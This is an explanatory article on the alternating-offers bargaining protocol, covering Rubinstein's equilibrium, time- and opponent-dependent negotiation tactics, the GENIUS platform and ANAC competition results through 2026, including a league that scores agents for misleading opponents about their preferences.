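# The alternating-offers protocol in research and competitions on automated negotiation

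## What is the alternating-offers protocol, and why did researchers on software agents adopt it?

The alternating-offers protocol (AOP) is a set of rules for bargaining between two parties who take turns. One party proposes a complete deal, and the other may accept it, make a counteroffer or walk away. Bargaining ends when a party accepts or leaves, or when time runs out. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game of this form in 1982, and from the 1990s computer scientists used it to let programs negotiate on behalf of people and firms, a field they call automated negotiation. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) calls AOP the most commonly used protocol in that field. The GENIUS testing platform and the ANAC competition rely on it, and Aydoğan, Festen and Hindriks (2017) describe a version for three or more parties, the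 stacked alternating offers protocol (SAOP).

Suppose a café wants to buy an espresso machine from a dealer. The café offers €800 with delivery in one week. The dealer asks for €1,000 and three weeks. The café raises its offer to €900 but still wants delivery within a week. The dealer agrees to deliver within a week but keeps the price at €1,000, and the café accepts. Each side can accept only the latest offer, so the café could not have accepted an earlier one. Either side could have left the negotiation at any of its turns.

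The café's strategy, not the protocol, led it to offer €900 at its second turn and accept €1,000 at its third. A strategy is the private method an agent uses to choose among the actions the protocol allows. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) treats protocols and agents' decision-making models as separate research topics. According to the paper, the rules of some auctions largely determine how a sensible agent bids, but under other protocols no best strategy follows from the rules, and agents that reason better get better results.

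The café and the dealer negotiate over two issues, price and delivery. Three possible prices and two delivery times make six possible deals. The issues and their possible values are called the domain. Each party scores every deal with a utility function, usually between 0 and 1. The most common kind is additive: the party scores each issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the issue matters, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. In this example, the café gives delivery a weight of 0.6 and price 0.4, while the dealer gives price 0.8 and delivery 0.2. If both parties score €900 at 0.5 and every other value at 0 or 1, the deals have the following utilities.

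| Deal | Café's utility | Dealer's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €800, one week | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| €900, one week | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| €1,000, one week | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| €800, three weeks | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| €900, three weeks | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| €1,000, three weeks | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The domain and the two utility functions together form a scenario. Each party also has a reservation value, the utility it gets if there is no agreement. If this is 0.3 for both, only two deals give both sides more than they would get without an agreement: €900 or €1,000, each with delivery in a week. The café might therefore have done better by repeating its €900 offer, since the dealer would get 0.4 from that deal and only 0.3 from no deal, but the café doesn't know the dealer's utilities. Most negotiations between programs also have a deadline, set as a number of rounds or an amount of clock time, after which both sides get their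 reservation values.

### Rubinstein's game

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied a much simpler case in which two players divide a sum of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, player 2 proposes in the next round, and the players keep alternating with no last round. Each player has a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a deal's value for each round of delay. At 0.9, a euro next round is worth 90 cents now. Both players know both discount factors, d₁ and d₂.

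The solution rests on two indifference conditions. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, and y the share that player 1 receives when player 2 proposes. Player 2 will concede no more than it must, and player 1 will take anything at least as good as refusing and getting x a round later. So

y = d₁x.

Player 1 in turn leaves player 2 exactly what player 2 could get by refusing and keeping 1 − y a round later:

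1 − x = d₂(1 − y).

Putting the first equation into the second gives 1 − x = d₂ − d₁d₂x, and therefore

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

With both discount factors at 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, and player 2 gets about 0.474. The first mover has a small advantage, which disappears as the two discount factors rise together towards 1. Impatience reduces a player's share more than moving second does. If player 2's factor drops to 0.8, for example, player 1's share rises to 0.714.

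The players agree in the first round because delay wastes value that the proposer could have kept. If they settled in round two, when player 2 proposes, player 1 would get 0.474 and player 2 would get 0.526. Those shares would be worth only 0.426 and 0.474 in round one. Player 1 does better by offering 0.474 to player 2 immediately and keeping 0.526.

This pair of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its strategy at any point, even after moves that the equilibrium would never produce. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) prove that it is the only one in their lecture notes, *Modeling Bargaining*. They let M be the most that player 1 could get in any such equilibrium when proposing. As responder, player 1 must accept anything above d₁M, so player 2 can count on at least 1 − d₁M when it proposes, and will not accept less than d₂(1 − d₁M) a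 round earlier. Hence M is at most 1 − d₂(1 − d₁M), which rearranges to M ≤ x. A similar argument shows that player 1 never gets less than x.

Small changes to the rules can greatly change how the players split the sum. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if there is a known last round and delay does not reduce payoffs, whoever proposes last takes the whole sum. If delay does reduce payoffs but only player 1 may make offers, player 1 takes everything, however impatient it is. The responder's share in Rubinstein's game thus comes from its right to make a counteroffer. Rubinstein also found that if each player loses a fixed amount per round, instead of having its payoff discounted, player 1 gets the entire sum whenever it loses less per round than player 2. But Osborne and Rubinstein report that when people play the one-round version in experiments, many outcomes lie around an even split or two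 thirds to one third, although in theory the proposer should take everything.

### What changed when the players became programs

Researchers on software agents kept the turn-taking and the rule that acceptance applies to the last offer, but they dropped most of the assumptions behind the formula. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* describes a setup in which both parties know every possible deal, but each keeps its own preferences private.

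Private preferences alone are enough to prevent this derivation. To find x, player 1 must work out what player 2 would get by waiting, which requires knowing d₂. When there are several issues, the agent also doesn't know how its opponent weights them. The dealer in the example does not know that the café would pay €200 more to have the machine two weeks sooner, so it cannot compute the offer that the café would be just willing to accept.

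An agent could instead assign probabilities to what its opponent might want and look for an equilibrium given those beliefs. Economists have solved such games, but they have rarely found a single equilibrium. In *Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation*, Binmore and Vulkan (1997) warn that when both sides have private information, the set of equilibria is usually large and complex, and that in some of them the two sides agree only after many rounds. Even an agent that could compute every equilibrium would have to guess which one its opponent was playing.

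Jennings and colleagues note that finding the best strategy is generally intractable because the number of possible strategies and interactions grows exponentially. They compare the problem to chess, where an optimal strategy exists but is too hard to compute.

Deadlines are the other large change. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* treats them as essential because negotiation cannot go on indefinitely. They also change the theory drastically. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied two agents who divide a surplus and each have a firm deadline that the other does not know. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything. Neither agent compromises earlier because offering a real split is a sign of weakness. An agent with plenty of time would not make such an offer, so the recipient should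 hold out for more. If the recipient does accept, the agent that made the offer learns that it gave away too much. In most cases, the discount factors, which determine the split in Rubinstein's game, have no effect on what either agent gets.

Sandholm and Vulkan's agents may make and accept offers in any order and at any moment, so their theorem is not strictly about AOP. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings found a related result for strict alternation in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*. In their model, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers on a price, and each has private estimates of the other's deadline and price limit. The agent with the later deadline again took the whole surplus, but here discounting mattered. How an agent should behave near a deadline therefore depends on which set of assumptions applies, and in practice a designer seldom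 knows this.

### How the protocol came into use

Alternating offers entered research on software agents in the early 1990s as a reply to critics who held that negotiation took so much time that it might not be worthwhile. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, responded with Rubinstein's result that agents settle in the first round if they take into account what they lose by delay. In their example, two agents must paint a wall, and one has the paint while the other has the brush. Each wants to do as little as possible, and both lose by waiting. With discount factors of 0.9 for the owner of the paint and 0.8 for the owner of the brush, the paint owner opens by offering to do about 29% of the wall, and the brush owner immediately agrees to do the other 71%. Kraus and Wilkenfeld assumed that each agent knows the other's preferences and that agreements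 are binding. They also let agents opt out of the talks, which Rubinstein's game does not allow, and gave conditions under which agents still agree immediately.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin took a different approach in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which received the Influential Paper Award this year from IFAAMAS (2026), the international foundation for research on autonomous agents. They designed rules for self-interested agents, whereas much earlier work, the award committee noted, had assumed that agents share a goal and cooperate fully. In each round of their monotonic concession protocol, both agents make a proposal at the same time instead of taking turns. If the proposals overlap, there is a deal. If not, each agent either concedes something in the next round or repeats its proposal. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends in conflict.

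Jennings and colleagues describe the strategy, named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, that goes with this protocol. The agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes, by just enough to make the other agent the next to concede. If both agents follow the strategy, they reach a deal that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other deal would make one of them better off without hurting the other. However, an agent can gain by deviating at the last step, and the calculations grow exponentially. Each agent must also compare its own losses with its opponent's, which is hard when preferences are private.

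Kraus and Wilkenfeld meanwhile continued to use alternating offers. In 1995 they and Zlotkin published *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints*, which presents a strategic model for agents that share a resource or divide up a set of tasks, and again takes into account the time spent negotiating. Sharing a resource raises a difficulty that the wall example does not, because an agent that already has the resource may gain from every round of delay. Kraus and Wilkenfeld had argued in 1991 that the agents can still agree without delay if the one that loses by waiting can opt out.

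By 1997 the protocol had reached a commercial project. British Telecom was using a system called ADEPT, in which agents represented up to six departments and negotiated the price, deadline and quality of services. Binmore and Vulkan, who worked with the project's researchers, modelled its two-party bargaining on Rubinstein's game and let the responder accept, refuse and leave, or refuse and make a counteroffer, as in AOP. They objected to ADEPT's fixed stopping time because an agent that knows when its opponent must stop can wait, then demand almost everything. They recommended ending negotiations at a random time instead.

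In their 2001 paper, Jennings and colleagues kept the exchange of offers, with agents making complete offers in sequence, but gave up the search for an equilibrium. They thought game theory was compelling where designers can pin down preferences and possible strategies, but unrealistic elsewhere. They favoured heuristics, such as those of Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), which are rules of thumb that aim for a good deal without guaranteeing the best one. They acknowledged that nobody can prove in advance how heuristic agents will perform, so researchers have to find out by simulation.

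Fatima and colleagues write that researchers applied Rubinstein's game to automated negotiation because it has a unique solution with immediate agreement, which fits what Kraus and Wilkenfeld wrote in 1991. That reason no longer applies when preferences are private, but Jennings and colleagues give another that still does. If an agent can only accept or reject, the proposer never learns what was wrong with its offer and has to keep guessing. A counteroffer indicates a region of deals the other side would like, even without an explanation.

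Jennings and colleagues describe their sequential protocol as symmetric, distributed and usable for one issue or many, but they do not argue for it over simultaneous offers, so the other reasons for its adoption have to be inferred. Its few, simple rules are easy to program, need no mediator and can be followed by an agent that knows only its own utility function. Nearly all the difficulty is in the strategy, which suits researchers who want to compare strategies.

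The protocol's sparseness drew early criticism. Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva (2002), in *An Extended Alternating-Offers Bargaining Protocol for Automated Negotiation in Multi-agent Systems*, observed that bargaining models for software agents generally adopted alternating offers, and proposed a looser version with eight actions, including arguing, revising one's own offer and deliberately delaying. A buyer could ask for a lower price without naming one, or a seller could rule out anything under $500 without committing to a figure. Delays could also convey information, since a negotiator who expects little from a deal loses little by being slow. The proposal was a two-page outline with a simulation planned, and it left open whether an agent should believe the arguments it hears. Vente and colleagues later tried a much smaller addition, which lets an agent attach to its counteroffer a value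 that it will never accept, such as a particular delivery date. In their simulations, this substantially reduced the number of messages, which was most useful when no deal was possible, and did not lower the utility of the agreements.

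## How does an agent decide what to offer and when to accept?

At each turn an agent must decide whether to accept the last offer and, if not, what to offer instead. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) gives simple formulas for both decisions and tests them by simulation. Most of the formulas had already appeared in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* (Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, 1997), which also proves that some pairs of agents are certain to reach a deal.

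The formulas grew out of ADEPT, the British Telecom project, whose agents prepared quotes for customers who wanted a telecommunications network. *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000) describes a prototype with nine agents, built for a simplified version of a process that had 38 tasks. Six agents represented BT offices and departments, such as sales, design and legal advice, and the other three represented outside firms that competed to vet the customers. In one example, BT's customer-handling agent in London would pay between £1 and £20 per customer vetted, and one of the firms wanted at least £3. The two sides also had to settle other issues, such as the number of customers and the penalty for breaking the contract.

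The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa had already shown how to compute an efficient deal between two parties with additive utility functions, like those of the café and the dealer. His method requires both parties to reveal their functions, which competing firms would rarely want to do. It also doesn't account for deadlines, such as when a video link must be agreed in time for a conference at 16:00. Sierra and colleagues therefore modelled the choices of a single agent that knows only its own preferences, instead of computing the best joint deal.

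### The acceptance rule

Sierra and colleagues call the sequence of offers that two agents exchange a negotiation thread. Each agent proposes only values within its own acceptable range.

When an agent receives an offer, it first works out the counteroffer that it would send next. If V is the agent's utility function, it accepts when

V(offer received) ≥ V(planned counteroffer),

and otherwise sends the counteroffer. In the 1998 version, the agent also rejects any offer that it considers after its deadline, which ends the negotiation.

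Suppose a seller asks for £11.50. A buyer that was about to offer £12 accepts, but the same buyer would have refused £11.50 earlier, when it was planning to offer £9. The agent needs no separate threshold for accepting, because the rule uses its next offer as the threshold. How fast an agent concedes therefore also determines when it accepts.

### Conceding as the deadline approaches

The simplest tactics depend only on time. For each issue, the agent computes the fraction α of its acceptable range that it is willing to give up at time t:

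α(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/tmax)^(1/β).

Here k determines the opening offer, tmax is the agent's deadline and β determines the shape of the curve. The fraction rises from k at the start to 1 at the deadline. A buyer, which prefers low prices, offers

min + α(t)(max − min),

and a seller asks for

min + (1 − α(t))(max − min),

where min and max are the ends of the agent's own range. At the deadline, each agent reaches its reservation value, which in this model means the worst value of the issue that it will accept.

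Sierra and colleagues give the example of a buyer with a range of £0 to £20 and a seller with a range of £17 to £35, so any price from £17 to £20 suits both. If k is 0.1 for both, the buyer opens at £2 and the seller at £33.20. Halfway to the deadline, the buyer offers £2.56 if β is 0.2, £11 if β is 1 and £17.67 if β is 5. Tactics with β below 1 are called Boulware and concede mostly at the end, while those with β above 1 are called Conceder and give up most of the range early. An agent with β = 1 is linear, meaning it concedes at a constant rate. Boulware and linear agents later became baselines in ANAC. A more recent competitor, SAC Agent, learns its concession rate rather than using one set by its designer.

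The two agents agree at about the point where their price curves cross. The table gives the agreed price and the share of the available time used for nine pairings, assuming a common deadline and frequent offers.

| | Conceder seller (β = 5) | Linear seller (β = 1) | Boulware seller (β = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boulware buyer (β = 0.2) | £17.1, 97% | £17.5, 97% | £18.4, 98% |
| Linear buyer (β = 1) | £17.5, 86% | £18.4, 91% | £19.4, 97% |
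| Conceder buyer (β = 5) | £18.4, 63% | £19.4, 85% | £19.9, 96% |

Against each of these sellers, the buyer pays less if it concedes later, and the seller has the same incentive to wait. If both are Boulware, however, they settle at the same price as two linear agents would, but with 2% of the time left instead of 9%. The incentive is more extreme for Sandholm and Vulkan's agents, which wait until the earlier deadline.

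In this example a deal is certain. Sierra and colleagues proved that two agents with time-dependent tactics and opposed preferences over a single issue will always agree if their ranges overlap and their deadlines are equal, whatever the value of β. At the deadline α is 1 for both, so the seller asks for £17 when the buyer is ready to offer £20, and the buyer accepts.

Agents that concede over time can miss a deal if their deadlines differ. Suppose the seller must finish by tick 60 and the buyer has longer. At tick 60 the seller asks for £17, and the buyer will accept only if it is ready to offer that much itself. A buyer that concedes linearly will be ready if its deadline is no later than tick 72. The limit is about tick 62 for a Boulware buyer with β = 0.2 and about tick 149 for a Conceder with β = 5. Waiting to concede improves the price, but it makes an agent much more likely to miss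 a deal if it misjudges how long the other side can keep negotiating.

Many later agents used the same acceptance rule, and *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* found that it was the most common in a sample of agents from the literature and the 2010 ANAC competition. The study combined the methods that three leading ANAC agents used to make offers with different acceptance rules, and ran 2,520 negotiations for each rule. With the most common rule, the agents reached agreement in 81% of negotiations and had an average utility of 0.683, counting each negotiation without agreement as zero.

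One of the best alternatives kept the standard rule but added another for the last 2% of the time. During that period, the agent also accepts any offer at least as good as the best it has received within a recent window as long as the time remaining. If 2 seconds remain, it compares the offer with those from the last 2 seconds. Agents with this rule almost always reached a deal, and their average utility rose to 0.762, even though their average deal was worth less than under the standard rule (0.764 against 0.843). Agents with a fixed acceptance threshold of 0.9 did badly, reaching a deal just 36% of the time and averaging 0.343. The opponents in these tests could not accept offers, which probably made the standard rule look worse than it would in ordinary use, where either side can accept.

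### Responding to resources and to the opponent

An agent may have reasons to concede other than the clock. Resource-dependent tactics use the same kind of curve but replace time with some other scarce resource, such as money or the number of possible partners. In the version that Jennings and colleagues describe for ADEPT,

α = k + (1 − k)e^(−NA/NM),

where NA is the number of agents currently negotiating with this one and NM is the number of messages sent so far. An agent with many alternatives can afford to be firm, while a long exchange of messages pushes it to settle. With k = 0.1 and one possible seller, the buyer in the example would offer about £12.90 after two messages and £18.30 after ten. With four possible sellers, it would offer only about £14.10 after ten.

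Imitative tactics instead copy the opponent's concessions, which protects an agent from making concessions to an opponent that makes none. Sierra and colleagues define three forms of tit-for-tat. Suppose a seller has come down from £30 to £27 and the buyer last offered £9.

- Relative tit-for-tat copies the proportional change. The buyer multiplies its offer by 30/27 and goes up to £10.
- Random absolute tit-for-tat copies the change in pounds, so the buyer goes up by £3 to £12, and then adds or subtracts a small random amount.
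- Averaged tit-for-tat is like the relative form, but it uses the opponent's changes over several past offers.

In each case the agent keeps its offer within its own range.

Two agents that both play tit-for-tat may never agree. In the 1997 model, an agent repeats its opening offer until it has seen enough of its opponent's behaviour to copy. If both agents use relative tit-for-tat, each then copies the other's lack of movement and keeps repeating its own offer. Without a deadline, this could continue forever. The random amount in the absolute form can break the deadlock. In the 1998 experiment, Faratin and colleagues had tit-for-tat agents start with a time-dependent concession, which gave the other side something to imitate.

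Relative tit-for-tat also works very differently for buyers and sellers, because a given percentage change is more pounds for the side with the higher price. The strategy keeps the product of the two latest prices constant, as long as the imitating agent stays within its range. If a linear seller opens at £33.20 and an imitating buyer at £2, the product is 66.4. When the seller has come down to £17, the buyer has risen only to £3.91, and they have no deal. If the seller imitates instead, a linear buyer that goes from £2 to £4 brings the seller down from £33.20 to its limit of £17.

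This example also shows an error in a second convergence result in the 1997 paper. Sierra and colleagues state that a time-dependent seller that moves first will reach a deal with a relative tit-for-tat buyer if the product of the opening offers is less than the square of the seller's lowest price. Here the product is 66.4 and the square is 289, so the condition is met, but there is no deal. The inequality should be reversed, so the buyer would have to open above about £8.70 to reach a deal.

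### Combining tactics into a strategy

An agent can use several tactics at once by taking a weighted average of the values they produce. Suppose a seller's time-dependent tactic produces £24 and its imitative tactic produces £23. If the seller gives the first tactic three times the weight of the second, it asks for 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 23 = £23.75. The weights form a matrix with a row for each issue and a column for each tactic, and each row adds up to 1. Sierra and colleagues use the term "strategy" for the function that updates this matrix as the negotiation proceeds. An agent could, for example, begin with all its weight on a Boulware tactic and gradually shift it to a Conceder tactic as time runs out.

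In their ADEPT case study, Jennings and colleagues describe a sample negotiation in which the weights change. BT's London agent has never dealt with the vetting firms before, so it starts by imitating them. As its deadline approaches, it gives more weight to time. The firm with the shortest deadline concedes fastest and gets the London contract. A second firm is negotiating with both London and BT's Edinburgh office, so it gives more weight to the resources it is using. When London rejects its offer, the firm accepts Edinburgh's latest one.

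The model has a weakness in negotiations over several issues, because each tactic sets the value of only one issue. If the café from the earlier example used a time-dependent tactic for both price and delivery, it would gradually offer more money and accept a later delivery. The formula would not lead it to keep the early delivery and pay more for it, although that trade would help both sides.

### The 1998 experiment

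Faratin and colleagues wanted to know which tactics work best in which conditions. They simulated one buyer and one seller negotiating over price alone, and tested single tactics without combining them. There were nine groups of tactics:

- three time-dependent groups: Boulware, linear and Conceder;
- three resource-dependent groups, which concede more as the exchange gets longer and differ in how much time they treat as reasonable;
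- the three forms of tit-for-tat.

Each group played against all nine, in two hundred environments with long deadlines and two hundred with short ones. The buyer's and seller's deadlines could differ, but their price ranges always overlapped. Utility ranged from 0 at an agent's reservation value to 1 at its best price, and a failed negotiation also counted as 0.

Faratin and colleagues expected Boulware to have the highest average utility when deadlines were long. Instead, the linear group did best, along with two resource-dependent groups that also conceded at a nearly constant rate. Tit-for-tat came close behind, followed by Boulware and then Conceder. Boulware agents earned a lot from their deals but made significantly fewer of them. This may be because, as in the calculation with unequal deadlines, a Boulware agent can still be far from an acceptable price when its opponent has to leave.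 The Boulware agents in the main runs were also very rigid, and in additional runs, milder versions did better the closer they were to linear.

The linear types also did better than a benchmark in which both sides truthfully reveal their limits and split the difference, which would give £18.50 in the worked example. Boulware agents sent the most messages, and they did worse than Conceder agents when Faratin and colleagues charged for each message.

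With short deadlines, most groups made fewer deals and had lower utility. Conceder now ranked above Boulware even before counting message costs, but the linear group was still the best. Two of the resource-dependent groups dropped sharply because they responded to the length of the exchange and ignored the deadline. Tit-for-tat kept a fairly stable rank in both conditions.

In the first runs, buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers with every tactic. Faratin and colleagues suspected the proportional forms of tit-for-tat, which bring a seller's price down faster than they push a buyer's price up. Removing the tit-for-tat groups reduced the gap, but buyers still did better among the fast conceders because the buyer always moved first. An extreme Conceder makes a cautious offer at tick 0, when the buyer opened, but gives up almost everything at tick 1, when the seller made its first offer.

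The worked example shows the effect if both agents have β = 50 and a deadline of 60 ticks. If the buyer starts, the seller replies with £18.27 and the buyer accepts. If the seller starts, the buyer replies with £18.59 and the seller accepts. Choosing the first mover at random removed the difference between the roles. The first mover also has an advantage in Rubinstein's game, but there it arises because delay makes a deal worth less, whereas here it is a side effect of the formula.

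A further set of runs varied the seller's opening offer while the buyer opened low. Sellers that opened near their highest price had higher average utility than those that opened near their lowest. The opening offer particularly affected how many deals Boulware sellers closed, because a Boulware agent stays near its first offer for most of the negotiation. Boulware sellers that opened near their reservation value closed almost as many deals as other groups, but earned less from each.

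Faratin and colleagues concluded that linear tactics are the best choice whatever the deadline, followed by imitative ones. This ranking depends heavily on the opponents they chose, because each score is an average over nine groups, three from each family, and the price a tactic obtains varies greatly from one opponent to another. In the worked example, a linear buyer pays £17.50 to a Conceder and £19.40 to a Boulware seller. Boulware would probably close more deals, and at better prices, if more of the opponents were Conceders, but it would run into more deadlocks if more of them were Boulware. Faratin and colleagues attributed their failed prediction about Boulware to the mix of tactics, and expected a population of only Boulware agents to behave very differently.

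Guaranteed overlap also favours agents that keep conceding over agents that walk away. A deal was always possible in these runs, so every breakdown was a missed opportunity, and steady concession usually led to a deal. When no price suits both sides, all nine groups would get zero, and both fast and slow conceders would keep exchanging offers until a deadline stopped them. An agent that recognised this early could avoid those messages by leaving, which AOP allows. None of these tactics has a rule for leaving before the deadline, and these runs gave no reason to add one.

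## How do GENIUS and the ANAC competition test negotiating agents, and what have they shown?

Faratin and colleagues tested only their own tactics. To compare strategies from different research groups, researchers need shared scenarios, rules and opponents. GENIUS, a Java platform that Lin, Kraus and colleagues presented in *Genius* (2014), supplies all three. Researchers can use its library of scenarios or add their own by listing the issues and giving each party a utility function. The platform enforces the protocol: it passes offers between the agents, signals each agent's turn and stops the negotiation at the deadline. An agent only has to receive offers and return an action, so any two agents can negotiate with each other, even if they were designed independently.

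GENIUS can run whole tournaments and measure the results. It has access to both utility functions, so it can evaluate a deal in ways the agents cannot. It reports each agent's utility, social welfare (the sum of the two utilities) and the deal's distance from Pareto efficiency. It also reports the distance to the Nash point, the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. For the café and the dealer, €1,000 with delivery in one week gives gains of 0.3 and 0.5, whose product is 0.15. At €900 the product is 0.05, so the Nash point is the €1,000 deal, which also has the highest social welfare.

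Baarslag and colleagues later split agents into three parts: a bidding strategy that chooses offers, an acceptance strategy and an opponent model. Researchers can then change one part and keep the others, as in the study of acceptance rules described earlier. A common opponent model counts how often each value appears in the opponent's offers and how often each issue changes. If the dealer drops its delivery time from three weeks to one but keeps asking for €1,000, the café's agent infers that price matters more to the dealer than delivery time. When several deals are about equally good for the café, the agent can offer the one the dealer probably prefers.

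Entrants to the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) now write their agents in Python for a newer platform, NegMAS, which can also run many negotiations within a larger simulation, such as one of a supply chain. ANAC's 2026 template still includes an example agent with the same three parts.

### From seven agents to linked deals

The first ANAC, in 2010, had seven entrants. They played a round-robin tournament under the alternating-offers protocol in three scenarios, with a limit of three minutes per negotiation. Each agent knew its own additive utility function but not its opponent's. The organisers put the average utilities from each scenario on a common scale and ranked the agents by their mean score across all three.

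Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won. It used the average and spread of the utilities it had been offered to estimate the best deal it could get, and lowered its demands towards that estimate as time passed. It therefore adjusted to what each opponent seemed willing to give, unlike Boulware and Conceder tactics, which follow the same concession curve against every opponent. Other agents beat it in individual scenarios, but it did well in all three.

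The organisers have since used AOP repeatedly while changing the task. In some editions, agents had to learn from earlier negotiations, and in others, negotiations had more than two parties. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in that year's main contest between agents, the Automated Negotiation League. A "center" agent negotiates with several "edge" agents one after another, using AOP each time, and its utility depends on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter negotiates salary and office days with a series of employers and gets the utility of the best deal. In another, a buyer wants ten units of a product in total, and its utility falls towards zero the further its total is from ten.

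How hard the buyer should push the first seller for all ten units depends on what it expects from the others, because if it settles for six, it still needs four more. The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with the number of negotiations. If each negotiation can end in 20 ways, counting no deal, five in a row can end in 3.2 million ways. Memory use was the biggest difficulty for many of the 17 teams that entered.

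The two winners dealt with this differently. RUFL, from Rutgers University, built a tree of possible future deals to estimate each choice's expected utility. It gave branches with higher expected utility a higher probability and stopped searching at a fixed depth. SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, acted as if it would make no further deals, which removed the need to search. It used a time-dependent tactic, but set the concession rate with a model trained by trial and error.

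| Agent | Score as center | Score as edge | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

The final score is the average of an agent's scores in the two roles. SAC Agent and RUFL tied for first because SAC Agent's lead as center equaled RUFL's lead as edge. All three agents scored very low as edge, probably because a center agent that has other partners or already has a good deal has little need to concede.

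The ranking also changed between qualifying and the final. In the qualifying results on ANAC's *ANL 2025* page, SAC Agent came first and RUFL third, but UFunAtAgent was 11th of the 12 finalists. ProbaBot, second in qualifying, did not make the final top three. An agent's place evidently depends a good deal on which opponents and scenarios it meets.

### The 2026 deception task

In 2026, agents had to mislead their opponents about what they wanted. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna and Bart dividing a basket of fruit. Bart likes bananas best and Anna likes them least. If Anna pretends to love bananas too, she can "give them up" in exchange for the apples and cherries, and Bart will think he got a good deal.

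The agents negotiate under AOP with a known number of rounds. Agent A's score after a negotiation with agent B is

adv(A) + τ(A)/(τ(A) + τ(B)).

The first term is A's advantage from the deal. It is the utility of the deal minus A's reservation value, divided by the most that A could have gained over its reservation value. The second term is A's share of one extra point, which the two agents divide according to how well each has estimated the other's preferences. Here τ(A) measures the quality of A's estimate of B's utility function:

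τ(A) = (1 + d)/2,

where d is Kendall's rank correlation. To compute d, take every pair of possible deals and check whether A's estimate puts them in the same order as B's true utilities do. If there are no ties, d is the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. A perfect estimate has τ = 1 and a completely reversed one has τ = 0. (The rules call this a "distance", but a high value means a good estimate.) An agent therefore gains both by reading its opponent well and by being hard to read.

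Suppose the café and the dealer agree on €1,000 and one week. With reservation values of 0.3, the café's advantage is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.43 and the dealer's is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.71. The café has ranked the dealer's preferences perfectly, so its τ is 1. The dealer knows the café wants a low price and early delivery, but wrongly thinks the café gives price a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.2. It orders 12 of the 15 pairs of deals correctly and 3 incorrectly, so d is 0.6 and the dealer's τ is 0.8. The café gets 1/1.8 = 0.56 of the extra point and the dealer gets 0.44, so the final scores are 0.98 for the café and 1.16 for the dealer.

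Suppose the café has persuaded the dealer that it mainly wants the *later* delivery, giving that a weight of 0.6. The dealer now gets only 6 of the 15 pairs right, and its τ drops to 0.4. With the same deal, the café's share of the point rises to 0.71, and it wins by 1.14 to 1.00.

Deception of this kind is risky under AOP because the opponent can accept any offer. To seem keen on late delivery, the café has to offer it. It could safely propose €800 and three weeks, since the dealer would prefer no deal. But if it proposed €1,000 and three weeks, the dealer would accept immediately, and the café would be worse off than if it had walked away. The café can't see the dealer's utilities, so it has to guess which bluffs are safe.

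ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The frozen leaderboard on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* page is a separate tournament table, not the final result. ChangAgent is first on that leaderboard with 5,154 points after 25,600 negotiations between all the agents, and the organisers' default agent is last with 1,245. Snake, in third place, broke a naming rule and is not among the 32 entries listed for the official competition.

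Another 2026 league had agents negotiate with people. The rules in ANAC's *Call for Submissions* kept AOP but let agents attach text to their offers to explain or persuade. The organisers could hold a first round in which language models with different personalities stood in for people, but later rounds used human negotiators recruited online. ANAC ranked the agents by the utility they obtained and also assessed how their human partners perceived them. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* page, there were separate winners for individual advantage and subjective evaluation.

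### MiCRO, a simple strategy that beat leading entrants

Dave de Jonge challenged the value of the older ANAC scenarios in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022). MiCRO is a strategy with no opponent model, no learning and no concession curve. It works as follows:

1. List all possible deals from best to worst for oneself, leaving out those below the reservation value.
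2. Count how many different offers each side has made so far.
3. If the opponent has made at least as many as MiCRO has, get ready to make the next offer on the list. Otherwise, get ready to repeat an earlier offer, chosen at random.
4. Accept the opponent's offer if it is at least as good as the worst offer that MiCRO is now willing to make.

MiCRO thus makes one small concession for each new offer it receives, and an opponent that repeats itself soon gets nothing more.

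If both the café and the dealer use MiCRO and the café starts, they repeat their original exchange exactly. Each opens with its best deal and then offers its second-best, which for the dealer is €1,000 and one week. The café's next offer would have been that same deal, so it accepts. The two agents reach the Nash point without estimating each other's preferences. They reach the same deal if the dealer starts.

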